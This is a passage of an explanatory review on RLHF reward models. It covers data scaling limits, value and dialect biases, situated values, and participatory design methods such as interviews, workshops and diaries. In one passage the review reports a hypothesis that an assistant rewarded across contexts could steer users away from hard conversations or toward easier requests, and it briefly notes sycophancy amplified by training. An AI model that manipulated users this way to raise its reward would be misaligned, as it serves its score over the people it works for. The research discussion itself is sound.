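where σ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, M is the number of comparisons, and K is the divergence budget, meaning how far the policy may move from the starting model in KL terms. The remaining symbol, p, is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They also show that a suitable choice of comparisons achieves a gain of roughly this size. Whichever of K and log(1 + 2pM) is smaller sets the limit. If it is K, more data will not help. If it is the data term, pushing the policy further adds nothing and risks overoptimisation.

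The data term grows very slowly. With p = 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.9σ and a million allow up to 5.4σ, so a thousand times as much data multiplies the ceiling by only about 1.4. This factor depends on p, and is about 1.8 if only one answer in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt. Finding the best answer is a bit like finding the tallest person in a random crowd, who is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average height in a crowd of a thousand and about 4.9 in a crowd of a million.

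To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. For every proxy, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any amount of optimisation. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The pattern largely held when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

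However, a curve based on log M explained 99.0% for that proxy, and the difference is too small to tell the two apart. If the gain were proportional to log M, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would double it. The larger proxies fit the square root better, at least without noise. Diminishing returns therefore look well established for this setup, but the figure of 1.4 relies on the theory, and a million comparisons is beyond the range tested.

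The result gives some support to the idea that developers should stop buying comparisons, but much less to the idea that they should start interviewing people. The ceiling would stay the same even if developers knew the exact true reward of every answer they had compared. Replacing choices with careful ratings of the same answers would therefore not raise the ceiling, although it might help a policy get closer to it.

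A reason for a choice, such as "I don't walk on unlit roads at night", also applies to thousands of answers that nobody has compared. Aouad and colleagues' theory can't represent this, because it treats the reward of each answer as independent of all the others. It therefore can't show whether collecting reasons would work better than collecting more choices.

These experiments also use a gold model in place of human judges. The model applies one fixed standard, while people can get tired or change their minds after seeing what the policy does. If the policy neglects something that people care about but the gold model does not score, the experiments will not count that as a loss. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

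### What else gets into the reward

A reward model starts as a language model and keeps some of what it learned earlier, even though it is meant to summarise its annotators' judgements. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every item in its vocabulary as a possible answer.

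The Llama-based models ranked words about agency, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about communion, such as "love" and "friends", lower. The differences were moderate (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations), and communion words outnumbered agency words in the average top ten for both families. The researchers found the same pattern in the underlying language models, before any reward training.

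They then trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical comparisons. On one collection of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed the same. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even that did not close a similar gap between these models and ones built on Alibaba's Qwen. One-word answers are a crude test, and a preference for "freedom" over "love" may not matter much for practical questions. Still, two developers could use the same data and procedure and end up with reward models that have different values because they started from different models.

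In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) examined whose opinions reward models score highly. Elle gave seven open reward models 493 questions from American opinion surveys, converted each model's scores for the possible answers into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. How closely the percentages matched people's answers overall depended mostly on the model, but the ranking of groups by closeness was fairly consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. The best match was with people from the American South with less formal education. Telling the models to answer as a member of a particular group made little difference.

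Reward scores have no natural scale, so the percentages depend partly on how widely a model spreads its scores. A model that gives nearly the same score to every answer will look close to any group whose members are evenly divided, which might account for some of the consistency. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, and newer models may differ.

The clearest evidence that reward models serve a particular group worse concerns African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) took 1,843 items from a standard test of reward models, each with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and used rules to translate them from what they call White Mainstream English into African American Language. All 17 reward models they tested picked the better answer less often after translation,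 by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave out a PIN when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored the refusal lower when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The models also gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English, even when the prompt was in African American Language. A chatbot trained on those scores would tend to steer people away from their own way of speaking. But the bias was strong only in the translated texts. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets, nine models scored the African American Language version higher, six scored the mainstream version higher, and two showed no significant difference. Neither test is ideal, because the translation rules can produce unnatural sentences and tweets are unlike the answers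 that reward models normally judge. It is also not obvious that a chatbot should reply in the user's dialect. Mire and colleagues mention a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used it less trustworthy than one that did not, and they recommend giving speakers a say.

A reward model can do well on a standard test and still have problems like these. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models for stereotyping. Leading reward models gave higher scores to sentences that went against stereotypes about race and religion, but favoured stereotypical sentences about gender and occupation. These opposite biases can average out to near zero, making a model look neutral. Models that did better on the standard test tended to avoid stereotypes about race (a correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52), but not gender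 (−0.37).

Developers can correct some biases once they know about them, though the corrections can go too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. An older model scored long answers too highly, which is a common fault. Several newer ones, trained on data selected to prevent this, penalised length instead and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five penalised expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues reduced both biases by removing a single pattern from the models' internal calculations. The same method did not work well on the tendency to reward agreement with the user, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) attributes to a bias in the learned reward that further training magnifies.

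### Why developers use learned rewards anyway

Without people's choices, many tasks would have no usable reward. Lambert defends the method mainly on the grounds that nobody can write a formula for what people like in an answer, but people can usually tell a good answer from a bad one, even if they could not have written it. The introduction to Lambert's RLHF Book compares two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One tells them to stop overthinking it, and the other acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run. Most people would see the difference immediately, but few could define it well enough for a computer to measure. Developers now also train models on tasks whose results can be checked, such as mathematics problems, but the tact of a reply cannot be checked in this way.

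A reward model can also apply these judgements far more often than people could. In Aouad and colleagues' tests, each proxy scored just over a million answers, which would take one person almost a year of continuous work at 30 seconds each. Training needs scores on that scale, for answers generated after the annotators have finished. Asking people about every answer would be slow and very expensive, and a hand-written formula would miss most of what they notice.

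The same property makes a reward model easier to examine than its millions of parameters suggest. Nobody can read it like the formula for the car journey, but anyone with access can have it score any text. Christian, Elle, Mire and their colleagues all found biases this way, and could not have asked the original annotators the same questions. This method reveals a bias only if someone thinks of the right test.

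No test of this kind can recover a reason that the data does not contain. One annotator may choose the bus at night because she is afraid of the dark, and another because his knee hurts, but their choices look the same in the data. At noon the first would happily walk and the second would still want the bus. The reward model cannot learn this difference unless someone also asks them about a journey at noon.

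## Why the same value asks for different things in different situations

Two annotators may both want to get home safely, but the one who is afraid of the dark needs a lit street and the one whose knee hurts needs a short walk. Safety is a *situated value*: its meaning, importance and practical requirements depend on the person and the situation. In *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024) argue that human values are generally situated and that RLHF handles them badly. The paper uses hypothetical examples and reports no experiment.

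A situation here means the user (including past experience and mood), the AI system (including its tone and interface) and the surroundings (including culture and friends), all at one point in time. This is broader than what computer scientists usually call context, which tends to be a fixed list of settings.

### Three ways a value can vary

People can interpret the same value differently. Arzberger and colleagues give the example of a post that blames immigrants for all of a country's problems. Some readers see hate speech because the post scapegoats a group, while others see frustration or a political opinion. Fairness also has rival interpretations. John Rawls argues that a fair arrangement makes the worst-off people as well off as possible. Aristotle argues that it treats like cases alike. Michael Walzer argues that each kind of good, such as work or health, has its own rules of distribution.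 A lender who follows Aristotle gives two applicants with the same finances the same terms, whereas one who follows Rawls might favour the applicant with worse prospects.

Even people who interpret a value the same way may need different means to act on it. Under Rawls's view, a lender should above all avoid approving loans that people can't repay, because debt leaves them even worse off. A diagnostic system should above all avoid ruling out a disease that the patient has, because an untreated illness is hard to put right later. Hate speech also takes different forms, so a list of banned words catches a message that contains a racial slur but misses one that suggests, without any offensive words, that certain people don't belong in the community.

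People also have different priorities. Two people may agree that a post is hateful but disagree about removing it, because one gives more weight to freedom of speech.

Some of these differences are harder for a formula to handle than others. In a weighted sum such as the one for the car journey, a change of priority only requires changing the weights. A change of means requires different measurements. A disagreement about interpretation is harder to handle because people want different quantities measured under the same name, and adjusting the weights won't help if the formula contains only one of those quantities.

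### Knowledge from a particular position

Arzberger and colleagues take the idea of situatedness from feminist epistemology, a branch of philosophy that studies how gender and social position affect what people know. In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) argued that everyone sees the world from a particular place, and called the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere a "god trick". She still wanted faithful accounts of a real world, rather than treating all opinions as equally good, and thought people were more likely to produce such accounts if they admitted where they were looking from.

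*Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (Harding, 1993) recommends starting research from the lives of people with little power, because those who benefit from an arrangement seldom question it. In one example, drawn from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, women did most of the work of caring for bodies and homes. This freed men in ruling groups for abstract work and made it hard for those men to see caring as work at all. A researcher who started from the men's lives would probably not ask who did the caring or why. In Harding's view, starting from the women's lives leads to better questions, but the answers may lie elsewhere, for instance in the decisions of policymakers.

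In alignment, a company's written definition of "harmful" also reflects the perspective of the people who wrote it. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, note that the researchers who built InstructGPT openly said it reflected their own and their annotators' preferences. Many researchers are less explicit. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

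### What RLHF leaves out

Arzberger and colleagues criticize every stage of RLHF, starting with who gives the feedback. In 2022 figures, about half of InstructGPT's annotators were from the Philippines or Bangladesh, and 68% of the people who evaluated an early Anthropic assistant were white. A better demographic match would not be enough, because annotators say only which answer is better, not why or in what circumstances. Common quality checks also treat each question as having one right answer, so an annotator who notices something the others miss can look careless. Peter and Devlin add that annotators under pressure often give the answers they think the client expects, which limits what a company can learn by hiring a more diverse group.

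At the next stage, developers usually fit one reward model to everyone's choices, although annotators agree with each other only 63% to 77% of the time. Arzberger and colleagues would prefer several reward functions and a way to inspect which values each has learned. They also criticise the finished system for not adapting to what its users value in their situation.

Arzberger and colleagues' main example concerns advice about stress. An annotator under acute stress compares an answer full of practical tips with a sympathetic one, and picks the sympathetic one. They say RLHF treats this as a preference for sympathy in all situations. That claim is too strong, because a reward model scores the answer together with the prompt. If her prompt said she had been crying all night, the model could learn to favour sympathy after similar messages. The problem arises when the prompt doesn't mention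 her stress.

Suppose 30% of the people who type "How do I deal with stress?" are in acute distress, and 90% of them want sympathy rather than tips, compared with 20% of everyone else. Overall, 41% want sympathy and 59% want tips, so a reward model fitted to their choices scores tips about 0.36 higher. A policy trained hard to maximize that score will give tips to nearly everyone, which suits 59% of them. If the system could tell who was in distress, it could give those people sympathy and everyone else tips, which would suit 83%.

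Annotators may also be calmer at work than users are when they ask for help. If only 5% of annotators are in distress, the gap in favour of tips grows to about 1.2, even if the annotators match the users in age and nationality.

### Adding context to the reward

An engineer could address this by giving the reward model the context as another input. Instead of r(x, y), which scores answer y to prompt x, the model would learn r(x, y, c), where c describes the context. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this approach for systems with a limited job. They also think a single score is often reasonable in narrow settings, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one value against another.

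Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see a risk in systems that operate across many contexts and add up the reward from all of them. If an assistant typically earns 8 points for helping a calm user and 5 for helping a distressed one, it can raise its total by steering people away from difficult conversations. It might also persuade them to ask for easier things. A possible remedy is to build systems that rank outcomes within a given sequence of contexts but have no preference between sequences, though the researchers say it is unclear how to do this at scale. The risk is much smaller when training scores each answer separately and the system has no influence over the next prompt.

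A reward function can therefore include context, c. But someone has to find out what c should contain, and users may be unwilling to tell a company that they are in distress or have a bad knee. The case for studying people's situations is therefore stronger as an argument about how to gather information than as an argument against reward functions.

### Preferences, reasons and roles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' more basic objection is that preferences leave out people's reasons. Words such as "honest" and "cruel" describe an action as well as judging it, so they partly explain why it is good or bad. These reasons help predict what someone would endorse in a new case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three steps: the person judges the options by each value separately, weighs the values where possible, and then chooses.

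Sometimes a person can't rank two options by weighing the values involved. In one example, she must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better without finding them equal. A small improvement to one option, such as an extra $100, would settle a choice between equals, but it probably wouldn't settle this one. A reward function has to give each option a number, so it can't represent options that are neither better, worse nor equal. There is some evidence that such cases are common. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites a study of choices under uncertainty in which about half of the participants did not fit standard models of rational preference.

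Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow norms that suit its role. In their view, a good assistant does not assume it knows what the user wants or pretend that a hard choice has an obvious answer. It gives weight to the user's values as well as the immediate request, and it respects other people's interests. They think RLHF already works partly in this way, since developers ask annotators to judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they personally enjoy it. This weakens the stress example a little, because an annotator following these instructions would try to pick the answer a good assistant should give, regardless of what she herself needed that day.

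Roles explain some of the variation. Peter and Devlin quote an earlier study's rule that a model should not pretend to know the user personally. The rule suits a general assistant but not a video-game character who is supposed to be the player's old friend. Li points out that nurses may be trained to focus on the whole patient and on speaking up for them, and physicians on diagnosis and treatment, so pooling their judgements could hide an important difference. Still, people can disagree about what a good nurse does, just as they disagree about fairness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate these norms, so it is important to decide who takes part.

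### Lived experience in AI development

Lived experience is what a person knows from going through something rather than studying it. *Towards Experience-Centered AI* (Gautam, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for using it throughout the development of an AI system. The people affected would help define the problem in workshops, and people with relevant experience would help choose and label the data. In the Masakhane project on African languages, for example, native speakers label and check the texts. Users' accounts of exclusion or discomfort would then inform the design, and teachers, patients or other users would test the system in realistic scenarios. After release, developers would learn about problems from diaries and community reports.

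Gautam and colleagues built the framework from existing literature and did not test whether the approach works. They illustrate it with cases from other people's research and call for large-scale validation.

One example from education is an automatic grader in a 600-student online programming course at the University of Illinois. Students explained in plain English what a piece of code did, and the grader judged their answers with 87% accuracy. Students were less likely to read the detailed feedback when the overall verdict was positive, so marking a wrong answer as right was especially harmful. In a final exam, wrongly failing someone might be the worse mistake.

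The study does not establish Gautam and colleagues' conclusion that leaving out students' experience led to failures in learning. The researchers found the problem by analysing how students behaved on practice questions and a later test, and Gautam and colleagues cite no comparison with a grader that students had helped to design. The case shows that developers need to know how people respond to a system, but also that they can sometimes learn this from behavioural data.

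One healthcare example is AMIE, a language model for diagnostic conversations. Specialist doctors rated it above primary care physicians on 28 of 32 measures, and actors playing patients did so on 24 of 26. Including the patient's side improves on tests that only check medical knowledge. But while actors can judge whether a doctor seems to listen, they may know little about living with the illness. The comparison also doesn't show whether attention to patients' experience made AMIE any better.

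### When experience misleads

People can be wrong about their own experience. A patient may blame a new medicine for a symptom that has another cause. Gautam and colleagues warn researchers not to treat personal accounts as unmediated truth, because culture and society shape them. Harding's position allows for this because it holds that starting from the lives of people with little power is necessary for the best research, but not sufficient. Developers could use patients' reports to decide which possible side effects to investigate, but the reports would not establish what caused them.

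Deprivation is harder to deal with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people adapt their preferences to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and that the new preferences are not better informed than the old ones. Someone who has always waited an hour for the bus may say that she doesn't mind. Her experience taught her not to mind, so consulting it does not remove the problem. Her choice between two bus timetables would not reveal this, but a researcher talking with her at least has a chance to notice it by asking what she would do with the hour or whether she would want her daughter to wait that long.

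Experience doesn't settle what is right either. Two people who have both been targets of hate speech may disagree about banning it. Arzberger and colleagues say that a situated understanding of values still rests on a moral theory, such as act utilitarianism, under which the right action is the one that produces the most happiness. They don't explain why someone who rejects that theory should accept the result. The formal approach has the same gap. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that expected utility theory covers how to pursue a set of preferences but not which preferences are acceptable.

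A practical worry is that if almost anything about a person's situation can matter, nothing learned from one conversation will apply to the next, and a general system becomes impossible. Arzberger and colleagues reply that situations have much in common, and that people who are alike in factors such as age, culture and location often share values. Developers could then have a system adapt to each user, which risks reinforcing the user's existing beliefs, or look for rules that people accept for different reasons, which risks overriding minorities.

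This reply is reasonable, but it brings back the demographic categories that they consider inadequate for choosing annotators. For the journey home, lighting and the condition of a person's knees probably matter more than nationality. Developers can test which factors matter for each task by checking whether adding one helps a reward model predict choices it was not trained on. In the stress example, including who was in distress would raise the share of correct predictions from 59% to 83%. Developers could leave out a factor that made no difference, at least for predicting choices.

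### Better information and the right to be heard

Two separate claims support involving the people a system affects. One is that they know things developers need to know. This is a claim about results, so it can be tested by building a system with and without their help and comparing how well each version serves people. It may hold for some tasks and not for others. Data on students' behaviour was enough to reveal a serious problem with the automatic grader. But testing reward models for dialect bias depended on someone thinking to ask about it, and Harding would expect experience to help most in raising such questions.

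The other claim is that people should have a say in systems that exercise power over them, even if developers could predict exactly what those people would say. Peter and Devlin make a political version of this argument. They argue that companies decide what counts as helpful or harmful in models that spread information on a huge scale, so better data about the public still leaves the companies in charge. Ahmed and colleagues likewise worry that replacing human annotators with AI judges could remove ways for people to contest a model's values. Judging whether a project meets this concern requires checking whether participants can change a decision, rather than how accurate the product is. Peter and Devlin found that the projects they reviewed took people's input without giving them influence over the final model.

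Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers might choose annotators who are most exposed to a harm, either because their interests deserve priority or because they know more about its effects. Both reasons often apply to the same people, but sometimes only one does. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could have a veto. Copyright holders might deserve one even if they had nothing to teach anyone about what makes a good story. A retired nurse who isn't subject to a hospital chatbot's decisions may still know a great deal about how it could fail patients.

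The difference affects when developers can stop consulting people. Li warns that participation takes resources, and that well-resourced groups can dominate it. If the purpose is to gather information, a company can pay people for their time and stop when interviews turn up nothing new. If people have a right to be heard, it can't stop for that reason, and it may have to help those who would otherwise be unable to take part. Some users in the 2026 workshop study by Arzberger and colleagues said they wanted more control, which is relevant mainly to the right to be heard.

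## Gathering values through diaries, interviews and design workshops

People who avoid an unlit road can usually explain why, but only if someone asks or sees them do it. Human-computer interaction researchers have developed several procedures for learning such reasons, which have definite steps, as the formal methods do.

### Watching people work

In contextual inquiry, a researcher visits a person's workplace, watches them work, and asks questions as they do it. In *Principles of Contextual Inquiry* (1997), Hugh Beyer and Karen Holtzblatt compare the researcher to an apprentice learning from a master. The visit lasts two to three hours. It opens with up to 15 minutes of ordinary conversation, and then the researcher explains that they will interrupt whenever something looks interesting. In the last 15 minutes, the researcher summarises what they have learned and the person corrects it.

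The researcher watches people work because they summarise when they describe their work from memory. A secretary told interviewers that she started her day by checking her messages. When they watched her do it, she looked first for anything her boss had left on her chair, then checked the answering machine, then the fax. An interviewer suggested that she dealt with urgent messages first, whatever form they came in. She replied that this was not quite right. Things from her boss came first because they were hers to do, while the other messages might be for anyone. An AI assistant that sorted her messages by urgency alone would have got the order wrong.

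A visit produces interpretations as well as a record of what happened. One user of an accounting program kept a sheet of account numbers next to her screen. She might have needed the numbers and found them hard to remember, or needed them only to match paper records. The numbers might also have been left over from those records, in which case the program could drop them. Each explanation calls for a different design. The same ambiguity arises in inverse reinforcement learning, but an interviewer can ask the user which explanation is right.

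Beyer and Holtzblatt recommend that interviewers offer an interpretation for the person to correct, because people tend not to know how to answer open questions about strategy. They argue that people in the middle of a task rarely accept a wrong interpretation, though they support this with anecdotes rather than measurements. They also warn that someone who pauses and then says "could be" usually means no. Interviewers also miss things they are not looking for. Of three people watching the same scientist, one might notice her paperwork, another her instruments and the third how she moves around the laboratory.

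AI use at work is harder to observe. *Configuration Work* (2025) reports that workers understate how much they use language models and keep quiet about uses they think would cause trouble. The researchers therefore met people in a studio away from their workplaces, where participants brought their conversation logs, annotated them and compared how different models answered the same prompt. For *Context Collapse* (2026), researchers interviewed people about their use of AI at work and invited them to demonstrate it. They collected 29 descriptions of actual prompts but only eight explicit ones of how people set the context for a request. People may well set context more often than they can describe doing so.

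### Three kinds of investigation

Contextual inquiry concentrates on the person doing the work, while value-sensitive design also considers indirect stakeholders. Value-sensitive design involves three kinds of investigation. The conceptual investigation determines whose values are at stake and what those values mean. The empirical investigation covers how people rank those values and, according to the Public Sphere Project's *Value Sensitive Design*, relevant laws and policies. In the technical investigation, researchers may examine existing mechanisms and build new ones.

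Friedman and colleagues applied this method to large office displays that gave workers a view of the outside. The values at stake included privacy in public spaces and the workers' well-being. In a conceptual investigation, researchers would identify passers-by as stakeholders, since a camera might show them to strangers. In an empirical one, they would ask both workers and passers-by how they felt about the system. In a technical one, they might examine whether a blurrier picture would protect the passers-by and still please the workers. A company that collected pairwise comparisons only from the workers would probably end up with the sharpest picture available.

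### Unfinished stories

Researchers can't observe people using a technology that doesn't exist yet, but they can use participatory design fictions, such as Liao and Muller's unfinished story about a robot nanny, to explore what people value. Each story has a setting, a character and a plot, and stops at a decision. In the nanny story, the parents have copied their friends' specifications and are about to change them to suit their own family. The friends are included to prompt participants to compare their own values with other people's.

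The format affected what people produced. In interviews, the researchers could ask for the reasoning behind each choice. Participants who wrote alone said more about what happened afterwards. The researchers asked the group to design the shop's catalogue, because its members would have struggled to agree on one robot. The catalogue let them pool the features they cared about.

Liao and Muller then looked for values in the stories. Some, such as accountability and trust, were already on published lists. Others were specific to childcare, including family traditions and the child's social development. Participants differed widely on how much autonomy and privacy the robot should have. In another story, an apple orchard owner had to choose between robot pickers and migrant workers, and some participants rejected the choice. One suggestion was to have people pick the most expensive varieties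 and robots pick the rest, an answer that a pairwise comparison could not have recorded.

### A diary of misalignments

*Co-Constructing Alignment*, which Arzberger and colleagues presented at a conference in June 2026, starts from systems people already use. Its participants were 12 researchers who used language models as research assistants. For two weeks, they filled in a diary form whenever a model's response didn't fit the situation, noting what they had asked for and why, where the response went wrong, what they did about it, and whether that helped. They then met in four groups of three for workshops of about three hours each.

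In the first half of the workshop, participants discussed what had happened, then why it mattered and what value was at stake. Each group then chose one kind of misalignment to work on. In the second half, the groups described how things should be instead and picked pictures that captured how that would feel. Finally, they sketched an interface.

One participant, P7, had used ChatGPT to assess the safety of a workshop and asked it about distress protocols, which set out what researchers do if a participant becomes upset. ChatGPT suggested that leaving out people in the middle of a mental health crisis would not fit a "lived experience approach", because the design would avoid certain experiences. This is coherent as a point about method, but P7 was asking about safety, and taking part could harm someone in crisis.

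P7's group gave priority to human care and to reflexivity, which means examining how one's own position shapes one's research. Its three members wrote that they wanted a model that would let them work with vulnerable groups "carefully and responsibly". P7 used goat-herding as a metaphor for the user's role, then sketched an interface in which the model describes its epistemological or ontological commitments, roughly what it counts as knowledge and what it assumes exists. A complaint about one piece of bad advice thus led to a request to see the assumptions behind all the model's advice, which a corrected answer would not have shown. The interface might not have prevented the bad advice, though, and a model's description of its own assumptions may be inaccurate.

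The other diaries mostly recorded ordinary failures, such as models inventing authors and sources. One participant asked broadly for publications on movements against slavery and got mostly American material. Another complained that ChatGPT called its code fixes "bulletproofs" when they didn't work. A few participants reported no misalignment at all. Arzberger and colleagues conclude that people experience misalignment less as an abstract ethical violation than as an unexpected response or a task or social breakdown. They give no counts, and the diary's definition of misalignment encouraged everyday examples.

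When something went wrong, participants usually rewrote the prompt, and the more technical ones were more willing to keep trying. One participant, P7, knew no prompting tricks and wasn't interested in learning any. In the workshops, participants proposed a world map showing where an answer's content came from, sliders for trading off one value against another, and a rudely named button for telling the model to shut up.

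Several workshop groups also considered it legitimate not to use the model, particularly when using it conflicted with caring for people. One participant proposed daily limits on use. The study did not measure whether anyone stopped using the model. RLHF would have trouble picking up ideas like these, because an annotator comparing two answers can't reply that nobody should have asked a model, and a user who gives up on a system stops producing data.

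### From notes to themes

Arzberger and colleagues analysed the diaries and sketches with reflexive thematic analysis, a method from the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke. Researchers read the material several times, label what they find with short codes, group the codes into themes, and check the themes against the material. Arzberger and colleagues classed the complaint about the "bulletproofs", for instance, as an example of overconfidence, under the heading of interactional and social breakdowns.

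Someone else might have filed it under unmet task expectations, since the code didn't work. Researchers who sort answers into fixed categories usually check for such differences by having two people sort the same answers and measuring how often they agree beyond chance. If the two agree on 80% of answers and would have agreed on 50% by chance, Cohen's kappa, a common measure of this agreement, is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

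Arzberger and colleagues deliberately did not calculate an agreement score. Two of them grouped the material separately, then discussed their differences to bring out several readings. In reflexive thematic analysis, the categories develop as the researchers read, and what each researcher notices depends partly on who they are. A high score would show that two people had learned to apply the same categories, but not that the categories were good. Instead of reporting a score, the researchers described their own backgrounds. Most of the team identify as White Europeans, and they acknowledge that their academic background may make them less sensitive to other ways of expressing values.

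This is a sensible position for a study that looks for possible problems and reasons. It is harder to defend once the researchers say one kind of problem is more common than another, because that comparison depends on sorting cases consistently. A developer who wanted to use the codes as training labels would also need to know whether a second person would assign the same codes.

### What twelve people can show

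A small study can find a problem without showing how common it is. Teaching slides from the University of Waterloo give a formula that usability researchers use to decide how many people to test. If a problem affects a share p of users, the chance that it turns up at least once among n of them is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The usability expert Jakob Nielsen found that one user encounters 31% of usability problems on average, so five users should reveal about 84% of them. With 12 users, a problem that affects one person in ten has a 72% chance of appearing, and a problem that affects one in a hundred has an 11% chance. A sample this small gives only a rough estimate of how common a problem is. If 3 out of 12 randomly chosen users report a problem, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 57%.

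The formula also assumes that the participants are a random sample. Arzberger and colleagues found their 12 participants through their academic networks, and seven of them worked in AI or human-computer interaction. Recruiting more colleagues would not reveal a problem that only people outside universities have. This kind of recruitment is common. The eight participants in *Trust in Vision-Language Models* (2025) were five students, two professors and a researcher, all from one university in Berlin.

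Organisers also influence the results, even if they stay silent during the design work, because they choose the topic and the materials. Arzberger and colleagues didn't give participants a list of values, to avoid suggesting answers, but they did supply pictures and a set of interface parts that included buttons and sliders. Participants then proposed buttons and sliders, probably because of those materials. In *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026), a study of social media and well-being, the researchers gave no input on participants' designs. In *Ohhh, He's the Boss!* (2025), which is about open-source software, the facilitator switched off their camera and microphone during the design work. Participants in that study could also choose whether to tell the group their role (developer, designer or end-user), which may have made it easier for users to disagree with developers.

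Participants also give up a lot of time. The workshops in the diary study took 36 hours of participants' time, not counting the diaries. At 30 seconds a judgement, the same people could have made 4,320 pairwise comparisons in those hours. That is enough to train a small reward model, but the comparisons would not have shown why P7 objected to the advice about people in crisis. In *Surfacing and Applying Meaning* (2026), eight LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan received about $10 each for a workshop of roughly 100 minutes. They preferred describing themselves in conversation to filling in a rigid form.

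The larger gap is that the imagined interfaces remain untested. Many participants struggled to turn a value into a concrete feature, and some sketches did not specify how the feature would work. Testing whether P7's disclosures help would require building them and comparing researchers who have them with researchers who don't.

### Turning an account into training data

The simplest way to train a model on P7's experience is to pair ChatGPT's advice with a safer answer and mark the safer one as better. A reward model can learn from this pair, but the pair doesn't show whether the problem was the danger to participants, the interpretation of "lived experience" or the tone.

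The developer could write a rule instead, such as "never advise researchers to recruit people in a mental health crisis". This rule keeps more of P7's reason for objecting, but it would obstruct a hospital team that studies crisis care with clinicians present. P7 was talking about one workshop and did not address the hospital's situation. Someone has to decide how far the objection extends, usually after P7 has left. P7's request to see the model's assumptions is also lost, because neither the pair nor the rule shows them.

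Workshop results that look easier to convert can still lose their meaning when developers turn them into weights. In *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI* (2026), participants sorted the needs they had identified into those a learning tool must, should or could meet. A developer might give these weights of 5, 3 and 1. But then a tool that fails one "must" and meets six "coulds" would score 6, while a tool that meets only the "must" would score 5. The participants presumably meant that no number of extras would make up for missing an essential feature. Keeping that meaning requires a constraint rather than a weighted sum.

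For *WeDesign* (2025), a workshop on public spaces, five teams spent three hours writing about 440 prompts for an image generator. A model can use these directly as input, but a prompt that asks for a ramp doesn't record who wanted it or what the others thought. Each team had two or three citizens alongside an AI specialist and an architect or planner, so a prompt may reflect the professionals' views as much as the citizens'.

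Neither Arzberger and colleagues nor Liao and Muller trained a model on their findings. Studies that retrain a model on workshop findings and then test it with the people concerned are hard to find. Arzberger and colleagues argue that existing techniques could connect the proposed controls to a model without retraining it, for example by adding a user's choices to its instructions or by filtering several candidate answers. They warn that the controls would be mostly symbolic without such a connection.

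Developers could use a safeguard from contextual inquiry, where the interviewer checks each interpretation with the person it concerns. A developer who turned P7's account into a rule could show P7 the rule and some answers from a model trained on it, including one for the hospital team. This would take perhaps another hour of P7's time and would catch some of the errors introduced between the diary and the training data.

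## Choosing whom to ask and combining answers that conflict

P7 could check a rule based on P7's own diary, but the rule would also affect other people, some of whom would disagree with it. Developers who collect comparisons and researchers who run workshops both have to decide whom to ask and what to do when the answers conflict.

### Who counts as the public

*Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) discusses three ways to get public feedback on AI. The first is to study what users already do, for example by reading chat logs or posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum. These data are natural because people had their own reasons for using the system. But a log of someone asking for a way home at night doesn't show whether she took the advice or felt afraid on the way. These data also leave out everyone who doesn't use the system.

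Researchers can instead recruit people and ask them questions. This gives them control over who takes part and what they discuss, but makes the situation less natural, which Serina Chang described as a direct trade-off at a workshop that Dai ran in August 2026. A typical academic study pays up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 American states, and it is unclear how this affects who signs up. Dai would not trust a poll to more than one significant figure, but thinks polls can still show the general mood. In polls presented at the workshop, AI experts and users of Claude were mostly positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was mostly negative, so a company that surveyed only its users would have missed the wider public's negative view.

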